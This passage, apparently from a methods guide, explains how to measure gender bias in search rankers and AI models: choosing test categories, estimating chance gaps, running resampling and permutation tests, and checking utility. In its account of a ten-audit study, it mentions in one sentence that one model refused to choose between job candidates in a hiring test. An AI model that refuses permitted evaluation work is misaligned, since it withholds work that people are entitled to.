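Testing only male-stereotyped categories would give an average gap of +22, because no negative gaps would offset the positive ones. But this average can't separate the effect of stereotypes from a general lean towards men. It also gives engineers a misleading target. If they shift every gap 22 points towards women, the reported average falls to zero, while the gap in the untested female-stereotyped categories goes from −18 to −40.

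The balanced list is more useful, provided the evaluator reports its two halves separately. The general lean is half the sum of the two averages, (22 − 18)/2 = 2, and the stereotype effect is half their difference, (22 + 18)/2 = 20. Evaluators can split the Grep-BiasIR queries this way using its stereotype labels.

The Japanese study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested finance and healthcare because the two sectors are at opposite extremes of gender composition. This is a good way to detect a contrast between sectors, but averaging the results across both could hide it.

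Gaps do not always follow stereotypes. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four models that process images and text more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was unclear, for example because they wore full protective gear or faced away from the camera. With slight pressure from the prompt, the models defaulted to male even for strongly female-stereotyped occupations. Gaps that all favour men don't cancel out when averaged over a balanced list, but an evaluator can't know beforehand which pattern a ranker will show.

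### Who draws up the categories

Categories usually reflect a theory about where bias does harm. For their fairness-sensitive queries, Rekabsaz and colleagues listed six areas with recognized gender equality problems: education, career, health, violence and exploitation, social inequality, and politics. They cited a UN Women report and a book by the sociologist Judith Lorber. Only career also appears by name among the seven categories of Grep-BiasIR, so a ranker that did badly on politics could fail the first test and pass Grep-BiasIR.

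These areas overlap. The query about the importance of a governor belongs to both career and politics, and the one about when babies start eating whole foods belongs to both social inequality and career. An average over areas that left out career would therefore still include both queries. Rekabsaz and colleagues published the areas and their reason for including each query, so others can dispute their choices. However, they reported each ranker's fairness as one score for the whole set.

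An evaluator can also derive the categories from the data. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared 29 versions of CLIP, the image-search model described earlier. They grouped photographs that the models represented similarly, which produced five categories: watermarked pictures, sports, music, walking and guitars. For each model, they then measured the gap between pictures of men and pictures of women in how well it matched captions to them.

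The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over the whole collection had the highest bias on the guitar pictures, a group that few theories of gender stereotypes would have led anyone to test separately. The ranking of the 29 models on watermarked pictures clearly resembled the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.59. For the other four groups, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. Some groups may have had little more than 100 pictures, so chance probably accounts for part of the disagreement.

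A third approach is to borrow a list. Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 entry-level US job postings to match the mix of Fortune 500 firms in an earlier audit. This leaves the researchers little freedom to favour a particular result and makes their findings easier to compare with the earlier audit. But the limits of the borrowed list also apply to the results, and this list covers only entry-level jobs.

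Many hiring audits use much shorter lists. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) covers three white-collar roles and one prompt, in which the model plays an expert recruiter. According to the paper, its results may not hold for manual, creative or highly specialized technical jobs, or for other prompts. With three categories, removing one moves the average gap by half the difference between that category's gap and the original average.

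### Queries chosen because they showed bias

Researchers also have to choose the queries within each category. Rekabsaz and Schedl built the best-known set of gender-neutral queries by looking for extreme results. They started with queries from MS MARCO, a large public collection of real Bing queries and web passages. They then ran seven rankers (BM25 and six neural models) and calculated how far the top ten passages for each query leaned towards male or female words.

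For each of the seven rankers, the researchers listed the 500 queries that leaned furthest towards men and the 500 that leaned furthest towards women. Many queries appeared in more than one of these 14 lists, so the 7,000 entries included 3,924 different queries. Three crowd workers then classified each query by gender. The researchers dropped the 174 queries on which all three workers disagreed. Of the remaining 3,750, they kept the 1,765 that a majority had marked as non-gendered. The final set is about 3% of the source, which Rekabsaz and colleagues say contained 55,578 queries.

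This selection makes sense for finding problems, because most queries provide little information about gender bias. But the resulting gaps come from some of the most skewed queries, so they don't represent the typical search. The same seven rankers were also used to select the queries and then tested on them, which can exaggerate their measured bias.

Suppose, for example, that a ranker has a gap of +30 on ten queries out of 100 and −30 on another ten, all by chance, and no gap on the rest. The evaluator keeps those twenty queries, so the mean absolute gap is 30. The engineers then retrain the ranker without any debiasing, and it has just as many accidental gaps, but on a new random set of queries. On average, only four of the selected twenty will have a gap, and the mean absolute gap will fall to about 6. The signed average would be about zero both times, because the evaluator selected equal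 numbers of positive and negative gaps.

A rough check suggests that this effect isn't the main reason BM25 scored lower than every neural ranker on the 215 fairness-sensitive queries, which come from the same 1,765, though the selection may have had a small effect. Three neural rankers of types that had taken part in the selection scored between 0.813 and 0.842, where 1 is the fairest. Three that had not taken part scored between 0.831 and 0.854. But RM3, a classical method that also had no part in the selection, scored 0.782, slightly below BM25's 0.786.

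Rekabsaz and colleagues also built a second set without searching for skewed results first. They took the queries of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track, a shared test of search systems, and filtered them in the same way as the MS MARCO queries, which left 30. Both sets use the same 8.8 million passages, the same rankers and the same fairness score, NFaiRR:

| | MS MARCO, 215 queries | TREC 2019, 30 queries |
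|---|---|---|
| Candidate passages in random order | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| BM25 | 0.786 | 0.984 |
| Two-layer BERT | 0.852 | 0.967 |
| Two-layer BERT, debiased | 0.915 | 0.986 |
| Four-layer BERT | 0.854 | 0.974 |
| Four-layer BERT, debiased | 0.931 | 0.988 |

On the TREC queries, every ranker was already close to the maximum, so debiasing had little left to improve. BM25 was well behind both original BERT models on MS MARCO but slightly ahead of them on TREC, which shows that the large differences on MS MARCO depend on the choice of queries. The TREC results don't show that BM25 is fairer, because the differences are tiny and the paper marks none of them as statistically significant.

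The MS MARCO queries test whether debiasing works where results are skewed, while the TREC queries come closer to showing how much skew an ordinary search benchmark contains. An evaluator who uses skewed queries should select them with a ranker that is not being compared and also report the gap for a random sample of queries.

### Categories used in the debiasing

Engineers often debias a ranker with examples from certain categories. If the reported average includes those categories, improvement in them can hide a failure to improve in others. Suppose debiasing removes a 42-point gap in the one category used for training and changes nothing else. The average gap over seven categories still falls by 6 points.

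In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on FairFace, a set of face photographs, with three kinds of query: adjectives ("a photo of a clever person"), occupations and activities. One method they compared was Berg and colleagues' earlier debiasing method, which learns from only ten descriptions of people, such as "smart" and "attractive". Another was a projection method, which removes the part of the text representation associated with words such as "man" and "woman". The table shows MaxSkew for the first 1,000 images, multiplied by 100; lower is better.

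| Queries | Original CLIP | Ten-description method | Projection | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 22.9 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Occupations | 33.7 | 29.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Activities | 19.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Average | 25.4 | 20.7 | 22.6 | 10.4 |

The ten-description method reduced the skew by 46% for adjectives, the kind of query it had learned from, but by only 11% for occupations. For activities the skew rose slightly. The average skew across all three categories fell by 18%, but without adjectives it fell by only 6%. The pattern was similar in a second set of images of people in natural surroundings. Projection improved adjectives and activities on FairFace but made occupations worse, so an evaluator who tested only occupations would have rejected it.

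SANER, the method proposed in the paper, improved results for all three kinds of query in both sets of images. Hirota and colleagues suggest that it works more widely because it learned from about 170,000 varied image captions. They chose the test occupations and activities themselves, so results on an independent list would be stronger evidence.

To find out whether debiasing works on a new topic, the evaluator has to hold out a whole category of queries. If the queries are split at random, the training and test sets cover the same areas, such as career and health. Rekabsaz and colleagues saved 160 variants of one debiased ranker and 80 of the other, then chose among them by cross-validation, using one part of the 215 queries to choose a variant and another part to score it. This kept them from choosing and scoring a variant on the same queries, but it did not test the variant on a new category.

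### Wording the developers already know

Even a held-out category is weak evidence of debiasing if the developers know its queries and have corrected them individually. In 2015, researchers reported that women were under-represented in image searches for several occupations, including "CEO". By the time Feng and Shah repeated the search in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), the share of women in Google's results for "CEO" matched current employment statistics, according to the University of Washington. But for "CEO United States", almost all the results on both Google and Bing were men. In the university's screenshots of Google, at least four pictures for "CEO" include women, compared with one for "CEO United States".

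Feng and Shah searched for images of ten occupations, with and without "United States" in the query, on Google, Baidu (China), Naver (South Korea) and Yandex (Russia). They collected up to 200 images per search. Adding the country changed the share of women on all four engines, especially in the first 50 images.

The paper compares the engines only in graphs. For Google, it also gives a score for each occupation with "United States" added. The score is the average divergence between the share of women in the results and their share in the real occupation, so zero is a perfect match.

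| Google query, with "United States" | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.189 |
| CEO | 0.172 |
| Cook | 0.149 |
| Biologist | 0.138 |
| Primary school teacher | 0.135 |
| Nurse | 0.115 |
| Computer programmer | 0.114 |
| Truck driver | 0.056 |
| Police officer | 0.049 |
| Engineer | 0.040 |

The search engine's average score is 0.116, but it would have been 0.170 in an audit of only the three highest-scoring occupations and 0.048 in an audit of only the three lowest. The lowest scores may not indicate real skew, since an artificial list that mixed men and women evenly scored 0.066.

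Feng and Shah conclude that search engines had corrected individual queries without fixing the underlying problem, an approach Shah compares to "whack-a-mole". Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Adding a country changes the request, and the pictures on the web that match "CEO United States" may include fewer women. The study also doesn't show that Baidu, Naver and Yandex had ever corrected these queries, yet their results changed with the wording too, so this sensitivity may simply be common in image search.

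Synonyms are a cleaner test because they don't change what the user is asking for. Feng and Shah found that "CEO" and "chief executive officer" returned clearly different shares of women, although the difference shrank as they counted more images. A test that used only "CEO" would have missed the skew in closely related searches. Someone outside the debiasing team should therefore write several versions of each query and keep them from the team until the final test.

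### The mix of people and images in the test data

The verdict can also change with the mix of men and women in the test data, even when the categories and wording stay the same. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained a classifier to predict people's occupations from their biographies and tested it on three versions of one test set. The original version kept the natural imbalance; for example, over 90% of nurses were women. The researchers balanced the other two so that every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, removing some biographies for one version and repeating some for the other.

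They calculated the difference between women and men in each occupation, then correlated these differences with the share of women in the occupation's training data:

| Difference between women and men in | Original | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, and it barely changed. Precision is the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses, and its correlation reversed. In occupations with many women, precision favoured women on the original test set but men on the balanced sets.

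An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, but also wrongly labels 2% of other women and 0.5% of other men as nurses. If the test set has 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses, 10,000 other women and 10,000 other men, the classifier labels 810 women correctly and 200 wrongly as nurses, a precision of 80%. For men, it labels 80 correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 62%. If the test set has only 100 female nurses instead, the classifier labels 90 women correctly and still labels 200 wrongly, so precision for women falls to 31%, while precision for men stays at 62%. The precision gap, male minus female, goes from −19 points to +31 without any change in the classifier.

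Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets for measuring a model's bias. But an unbalanced set that matches an employer's actual mix of applicants is a better guide to the errors those applicants will face. For a ranker, the same issue arises with any measure that counts how many of the top results are relevant, because that count depends on how many relevant items of each gender the test pool contains. A paired test avoids the problem because every document has a male and a female version.

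Image collections can differ in more than gender balance. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested debiased versions of CLIP on two sets of face photographs, UTKFace and FairFace, and on FACET, which shows people in less controlled settings. They reported MaxSkew for gender in the first 1,000 images. Methods that needed example images used UTKFace.

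| | UTKFace | FairFace | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 |
| Joint V-L | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.456 |
| Biased-prompts | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.460 |
| Reward gating | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 |

Debiasing methods often, but not always, do poorly on a new set of images. Joint V-L, which debiases the image and text sides of the model together, more than halved the skew on both sets of faces but reduced it by only 5% on FACET. Biased-prompts, the projection method from the SANER comparison, increased the skew on UTKFace and reduced it on FairFace. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model separately for each query that seems sensitive to bias, worked on all three sets.

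Some apparent reversals of the gender gap are too small to matter. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) compares six models' error rates for pictures of men and women, and reports that the gap changed direction for three of them between two sets of pictures to be captioned. The smaller set has only 119 pictures of each gender, so one extra mistake moves the gap by 0.84 percentage points, which is exactly the gap for all three models on that set.

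The differences between tasks in the same study are much larger. Two models, MiniCPM and Phi-3.5-vision, had almost equal error rates for men and women when they wrote captions. When they had to choose between "his" and "her" for pictures of two people, MiniCPM's error rate was 45 points higher for women and Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men. Testing either model on only one task would have given a misleading result.

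The examples in the prompt also affect the measured gender gap. In a related pronoun task with one person per picture, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women. After the researchers put eight examples showing only women in the prompt, it was 27.2 points higher for men. An evaluator should therefore keep both the prompt and the list of categories constant.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting categories

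1. Before running any ranker, write down the categories, the reason for each, the queries, the prompt, the metric and the weights. Include both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped categories, and date the list or publish it so that others can see it came first.

2. Draw the queries from an outside source where possible, such as a random sample of search logs or job postings. If a second set contains queries chosen for their skew, report it separately and name the rankers that selected them.

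3. Hold out whole categories from training and tuning, at least one of each stereotype. If the budget allows, debias the ranker several times, leaving out a different category each time, and test each version on the category it has not seen.

4. Have someone outside the debiasing team write alternative wordings for the queries, and keep these private until the final test.

5. Publish the signed gap and the number of queries for every category, before and after debiasing, and mark the categories used in training. Average the held-out categories separately.

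6. Calculate the average again with each category left out, and print the lowest and highest results beside it. For the four-category example, the signed average would read "+10 before (+6.7 to +16.7), 0 after (−11.7 to +11.7)". Do the same for the mean absolute gap. This range shows how much the result depends on any one category on the list, but it can't account for topics that the list never included.

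## How much of a gap is chance

A ranker with no overall bias toward men or women will still show a gap on almost any small test. Most rankers give the same scores every time, so the chance comes from the choice of queries. Small details of wording determine which version of a document scores higher, and twelve queries about child care are only a sample of the thousands an evaluator could have written. In one sample, the male version may score higher on five queries and the female version on two, while in another the female version may score higher on five.

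### The size of a chance gap

Suppose each comparison counts as +1 if the male version scores highest, −1 if the female version does, and 0 if the neutral version does. The gap between the preference shares is then the average of these values. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, use the same coding to compare two candidates. It gives

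variance of the gap = [pM + pF − (pM − pF)²] / n

Here pM and pF are the probabilities of a male and a female win, and n is the number of independent comparisons. The formula subtracts the square of the average from the average squared value, pM + pF.

If the ranker has no preference, pM equals pF and the subtracted term is zero. The gap then varies around zero in roughly a normal curve, whose average distance from zero is about 0.8 standard deviations:

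expected absolute gap ≈ 0.8 × √[(pM + pF) / n]

The table assumes that the neutral version wins half of the comparisons and each gendered version wins a quarter. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Standard deviation | Expected absolute gap | Range of 95% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 16.3 | ±40 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 12.6 | ±31 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 5.6 | ±14 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 2.0 | ±5 |

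A ranker with no preference would still show average gaps of 12 to 16 points by chance in the Grep-BiasIR categories, which have 12 to 23 queries each, if there were one comparison per query. Halving the chance gap takes four times as many queries.

The chance gap also depends on how often the neutral version wins. If its share of wins rises from 50% to 80%, the expected absolute gap over 20 comparisons falls from 12.6 points to 8.0. Debiasing that favours neutral versions can therefore shrink the measured gaps even if the ranker had no gender preference before.

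The gap between two shares in a poll has a larger margin of error than either share. Le and colleagues give the example of a poll with two candidates at 29% and 24% and a reported margin of 4 points. A simple random sample with that margin has about 600 people, and the formula gives a margin of 5.8 points for the gap, so the 5-point lead could be due to chance.

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that if a system were 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, an evaluator would need 11,903 examples to call it biased with 95% confidence. That is almost four times the size of WinoBias, then the largest test set of its kind. The figure is deliberately cautious because it uses a bound that holds for any distribution and assumes the largest possible variance. The usual normal approximation, with two equal groups and accuracies near 50%,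 gives about 1,500, which is still far more examples than most test categories contain.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose measuring fairness by the sample size needed to detect a difference between groups. The larger the sample needed, the less biased the system. In their face-recognition example, it takes a sample of 101 to detect one algorithm's gap of 12.89 points between Asian men and women, but 536,364 to detect its gap of 0.11 points between Indian men and women.

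### How chance affects each summary

Adding categories shrinks the chance part of the signed average, where accidental gaps cancel, but not that of the mean absolute gap. The worst-category gap gets larger, since each extra category is another opportunity for an extreme result. These are the approximate values for a ranker with no preference and 12 comparisons per category:

| Categories | Size of signed average | Mean absolute gap | Root mean square gap | Worst-category gap |
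|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| 7 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 35 |
| 28 | 3 | 16 | 20 | 47 |

A mean absolute gap of 16 points and a worst gap of 35 across seven small categories may be no evidence of bias. An evaluator should compare both measures with the values expected by chance instead of with zero.

Dividing a fixed number of queries into more categories increases the gap expected by chance. The expected mean absolute gap is 12.6 points for six categories of 20 queries and 17.8 points for twelve categories of 10. An evaluator who wants narrower categories needs more queries to keep this gap from growing.

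### Intervals from resampled queries

A bootstrap interval shows how much a gap might change with different queries. The evaluator draws queries at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For an average over categories, the evaluator draws separately within each category so that each keeps its original number of queries.

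The draws should take whole queries, with all their documents. The ranker's response to a query's wording may affect the results for all of its documents, so counting those results as independent can make the interval too narrow. If the results for two documents from the same query have a correlation of 0.5, twelve queries with two documents each provide as much information as 16 independent comparisons, not 24.

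Large audits face the same problem. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) counts every combination of a base résumé and a job as a paired observation, and calculates its intervals from 1,000 resamples. But scores for the same résumé across different jobs are not independent, so resampling the combinations separately would exaggerate the precision. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has about 2 billion data points and avoids this problem by averaging the scores for each entity before testing, so the sample size is the number of entities.

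Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for very small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy. Intervals from both the bootstrap and the usual normal formula contained the true accuracy less often than they should. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

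The failure is most obvious when all results are the same. If the neutral version wins all 12 comparisons in a category, every resample has a gap of zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of possible true values and update it with the data. If all combinations of male, female and neutral shares are equally plausible at the start, 12 neutral wins give a 95% interval from −19 to +19 points. This simple version assumes that comparisons are independent, so if queries have several documents each, the model needs to account for that grouping.

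### Shuffling the gender labels

A shuffle test shows what gaps the same scores would produce if gender made no difference. In a paired test, the evaluator swaps each document's male and female labels with a probability of one half, leaves neutral wins unchanged, and recalculates the gap. Labels for documents from the same query should be swapped together.

Suppose the male version wins five of 12 comparisons, the female version two and the neutral version five, a gap of +25 points. If the ranker had no preference between male and female, each of the seven gendered wins would be equally likely to go to either version, which gives 2⁷ = 128 equally likely outcomes. The gap is at least 25 points in one direction or the other in 58 of them, so a gap this large would occur by chance 45% of the time.

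This method works for any summary statistic. If the mean absolute gap is 18 points in the real data and averages 15 in the shuffled data, most of it could be chance. The evaluator should report both figures and the share of shuffles that produce a gap of at least 18 points.

Lists of real documents need more care, because the male and female items may differ in other ways. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a plain shuffle of group labels tests whether two groups have identical distributions, not whether they have the same average. If the groups differ in size and in how much their scores vary, the test can too often find a difference in averages that doesn't exist. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error before shuffling corrects this in large samples.

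DiCiccio and colleagues also describe shuffling labels only among items with the same true outcome. For a ranker, this means shuffling labels among relevant items and, separately, among irrelevant ones. Otherwise a list with more relevant pages about men could fail the test only because the ranker put relevant pages first.

### Testing the change after debiasing

The evaluator should run the original and debiased rankers on the same queries and analyze the change for each query. Suppose there are 100 queries with one comparison each. Before debiasing, the male version wins 35 and the female version 15, a gap of +20 points. After debiasing, ten of the male wins have become neutral wins and nothing else has changed, so the gap is +10 points.

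Both measurements use the same queries, and the results for 90 of them did not change, so the standard deviation of the change is only 3.0 points. A 95% interval for the change runs from about −16 to −4 points. If the measurements had used separate sets of queries, the standard deviation would be 9.2 points, and a 10-point fall could easily be chance.

Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, compared five paired tests for search systems. They simulated new queries from models of past results, so they knew the true difference between systems, and calculated more than 500 million p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no true difference. The t-test and the permutation test gave false positives about as often as they should. A common bootstrap test produced p-values that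 were too small, especially with few queries.

Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for its simplicity, but the permutation test also works for summaries other than an average. To test a fall in the mean absolute gap, the evaluator swaps the "before" and "after" results of randomly chosen queries and recalculates both mean absolute gaps. After repeating this many times, the evaluator counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

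Testing each category separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is about 30%. In the re-ranker study discussed earlier, Samuel and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the larger ones.

A result that is not significant does not prove the gap is zero. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) treats bias scores between −0.088 and +0.088 as neutral, because with 1,000 values per group such scores could arise by chance. This is a reasonable way to avoid naming a direction without evidence. But the paper also calls two scores equivalent if they differ by less than this amount, which does not follow. By the same rule, a category with 12 comparisons could count as neutral with a gap of 39 points.

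An equivalence test requires evidence that a difference is small. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance and tests whether the difference is above its lower limit and below its upper limit. Samuel and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 and concluded that re-ranking left the fairness score unchanged within it. Their scores were about 0.34, so a change of up to 15% would count as unchanged. To show that a preference gap lies within 5 points of zero, an evaluator would need about 540 comparisons, even if the measured gap were exactly zero and the neutral version won half the time.

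Rankers built on language models may also give different answers to the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work that found accuracy varying by up to 15% between runs of models configured to be deterministic. Its audit therefore measures how often decisions change when the patient's details stay the same, and compares the effect of changing race or sex with this noise. It also reports the smallest effect it could have detected, so readers can judge how much a null result means.

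### Subtracting chance from the spread between categories

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied summaries of how much a model's performance differs between demographic groups. They found that the common ones, including the maximum difference, the mean absolute deviation and the variance, all exaggerate the true differences. For the variance, the exaggeration equals the average sampling variance of the groups' scores, so they subtract it:

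corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. The formula also works for gaps in test categories. The table shows it applied to the invented four-category result from the section on averages, using the Grep-BiasIR category sizes and assuming that the neutral version wins half of the comparisons. The observed variance here uses the number of categories minus one as its divisor.

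| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Observed variance | 200 | 833 |
| Average sampling variance | 308 | 284 |
| Corrected variance | 0 | 550 |
| Corrected standard deviation | 0 points | 23 points |

Chance could explain all the differences between categories before debiasing, but not those afterwards. With only four categories, both estimates are rough. The same subtraction corrects the mean squared gap. After debiasing, it lowers the root mean square gap from 25 points to about 18. The mean absolute and worst-category gaps have no equally simple correction, so the shuffled baseline is more useful for them.

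A bootstrap interval for the variance needs a second correction. The original data already contain chance differences, and resampling adds new ones, so the evaluator has to subtract about twice the sampling variance from each resampled result. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true variance:

| True performance of the groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
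|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

When all groups were equal, the uncorrected intervals still always indicated a disparity. On real census data, a model that predicts income appeared to have different true positive rates across age and racial groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

### Chance in the training data

Debiasing often means retraining the ranker, and two models trained in the same way on different samples can have different gaps. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023) measured this variation for a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000) from a collection of about 400,000 biographies. Each sample kept the original share of men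 and women in every occupation. They trained one model on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest.

The gender gaps varied more in smaller samples. With 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, even the direction varied, as most models identified male surgeons more reliably than female ones but some did the opposite. The overall sample size is misleading here, because the models trained on the smallest samples labelled only about 41 people in the test data as surgeons, compared with about 903 for those trained on the largest.

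Jourdan and colleagues recommend group parity for small samples, because it varied least. This measure compares the share of all men the model labels as surgeons with the share of all women it labels as surgeons. But it varies little partly because these shares are small. Forty-one people are 1.4% of a test set of 3,000, so the gap can't vary by many percentage points, even if the model is several times as likely to label a man as a surgeon as it is a woman.

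The experiment changed the training and test data together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The samples of 120,000 also overlap heavily, which makes their results more alike than those from independent samples would be. The experiment tested classification, but a retrained ranker poses the same problem. Testing one model before and after debiasing shows only whether those two models differ, so if the budget allows, engineers should train several versions with and without debiasing and compare the two sets of gaps.

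### Ten bias audits of ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tested whether different audits agree about which models are most biased. They rebuilt ten audit tools and ran them on ten frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tools had 12 to 40 items each and covered gender bias in 40 occupations. Some had the model choose between candidates, while others analyzed descriptions it generated or the pronouns it linked to an occupation.

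Eight of the ten tools detected bias, according to the study. The other two used questions about stereotypes that were so direct that most models gave neutral answers. But the detection test averages each model's absolute score, and chance alone makes that average positive. The test's intervals come from resampling the models, not the items, so they don't remove this effect. One of the eight tools, Discrim-Eval, had an average absolute score of 0.04 and an average signed score of 0.00, and the sign held in only 51% of item resamples. The evidence is much stronger for five tools with larger scores whose sign held in at least 95% of resamples.

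The tools did not agree on how to rank the models. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all tools put the models in the same order and near 0 if their orders have little in common. W was 0.07 for eight tools and nine models. This leaves out Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to choose between job candidates. For random rankings, W averages 0.12, and 83% of sets of random rankings agree at least as well as the real ones (p = 0.83). With so few models, the test can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

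The tools may disagree because the models are too similar for small tests to separate, or because the tools measure different things. To distinguish these explanations, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. They measured each tool's reliability by splitting its items in half and checking how consistently the two halves ranked the models, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. With the added models, reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, a tool that analyzes generated descriptions of people. Agreement between tools remained no better than chance, even among the six added models alone (W = 0.11, p = 0.68). They conclude that similarity between models limits each tool's reliability, but that the tools disagree mainly because they measure different things.

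They consider this interpretation better supported, but not proven. Noise could still explain part of the disagreement, because some tools remained unreliable after the weaker models were added. BiasLab's reliability was only 0.22 and OpinionQA's was 0.13. Two tools with these reliabilities would have an expected correlation of only about √(0.22 × 0.13) = 0.17, even if they measured exactly the same thing. The comparison with weaker models also left out Hiring and WinoBias, the two most reliable tools in the original test.

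The direction of the bias varied with the test format. Models favoured women when they had to choose a job candidate (−0.37) or say whether they agreed with paired statements (−0.38). They leaned towards male stereotypes in generated descriptions (+0.57), pronoun links (+0.27) and an opinion survey (+0.19). The tests also used different items, so format may not be the only cause. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) looked for a reversal between formats reported in earlier work and did not find one. It estimated the format effect at +0.01, but the interval from −0.15 to +0.17 was wide enough to include a reversal of the published size.

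Guey and colleagues also tested age and social class. The tools' rankings again did not agree for class. They agreed somewhat for age (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but this agreement was no longer significant after the researchers excluded tools that barely distinguished the models. All the tests were in English, and the researchers did not check their rebuilt tools against the original published scores. They had also designed two of the tools, BiasLab and Hiring, themselves.

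Finally, they estimated how many items a tool would need to rank such similar models with a reliability of 0.8. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the factor by which a test with reliability r must grow:

factor = 0.8 × (1 − r) / [r × (1 − 0.8)]

| Tool | Reliability | Current items | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.56 | 12 | about 38 |
| Marked Personas | 0.39 | 40 | about 248 |
| BiasLab | 0.11 | 32 | about 1,000 |

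These figures are only illustrative, because the reliabilities are uncertain. The interval for Hiring is −0.54 to +0.97, so the 12 existing items might be enough, or 38 might be far too few. More items would make each tool more consistent with itself, but two tools that measure different things could still rank the models differently.

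## Checking that the ranker still finds relevant results

A ranker that orders documents at random or gives them all the same score favours neither gender. Debiasing can push a working ranker towards either behaviour, which shrinks the gender gap. Evaluators should therefore report every gap alongside the ranker's utility, meaning how well it puts relevant items first.

### Two measures of utility

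Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the first relevant result for each query. If that result is at rank r, the query scores 1/r, and MRR is the average over all queries. For three queries with their first relevant results at ranks 1, 2 and 5, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.57. Evaluators often count only the first ten results (MRR@10), in which case a query with no relevant result among them scores zero.

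Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) counts every relevant result. Each item has a gain, for example 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and the discount is the same logarithm as in the exposure weights:

DCG = sum over ranks i of (gain at rank i) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Suppose a query has two relevant documents, at ranks 2 and 3. The DCG is 0.631 + 0.5 = 1.131, and the best order would give 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so NDCG is 1.131 / 1.631 = 0.69. If the document at rank 3 falls to rank 10, NDCG drops to 0.56, but the reciprocal rank stays at 0.5.

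### How useless rankers score

Suppose each query has 100 candidates, of which one is relevant, and the evaluator also runs a paired test with 20 documents per category.

| Ranker | Gap in the paired test | MRR@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and indifferent to gender | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random order | 0 on average, but typically about 15 points either way in one category | 0.029 | 0.045 |
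| Same score for everything, ties in random order | exactly 0 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Same score for everything, ties in their original order | exactly 0 | same as the original order | same as the original order |

The last row can mislead an evaluator. Many re-rankers receive a list that BM25 has already sorted. If the re-ranker scores every document equally and the software keeps tied documents in their original order, the output is BM25's ranking, with the same utility and gender imbalance. If a test file lists the relevant document first, the same re-ranker gets a perfect MRR. Shuffling the candidates before scoring prevents both errors.

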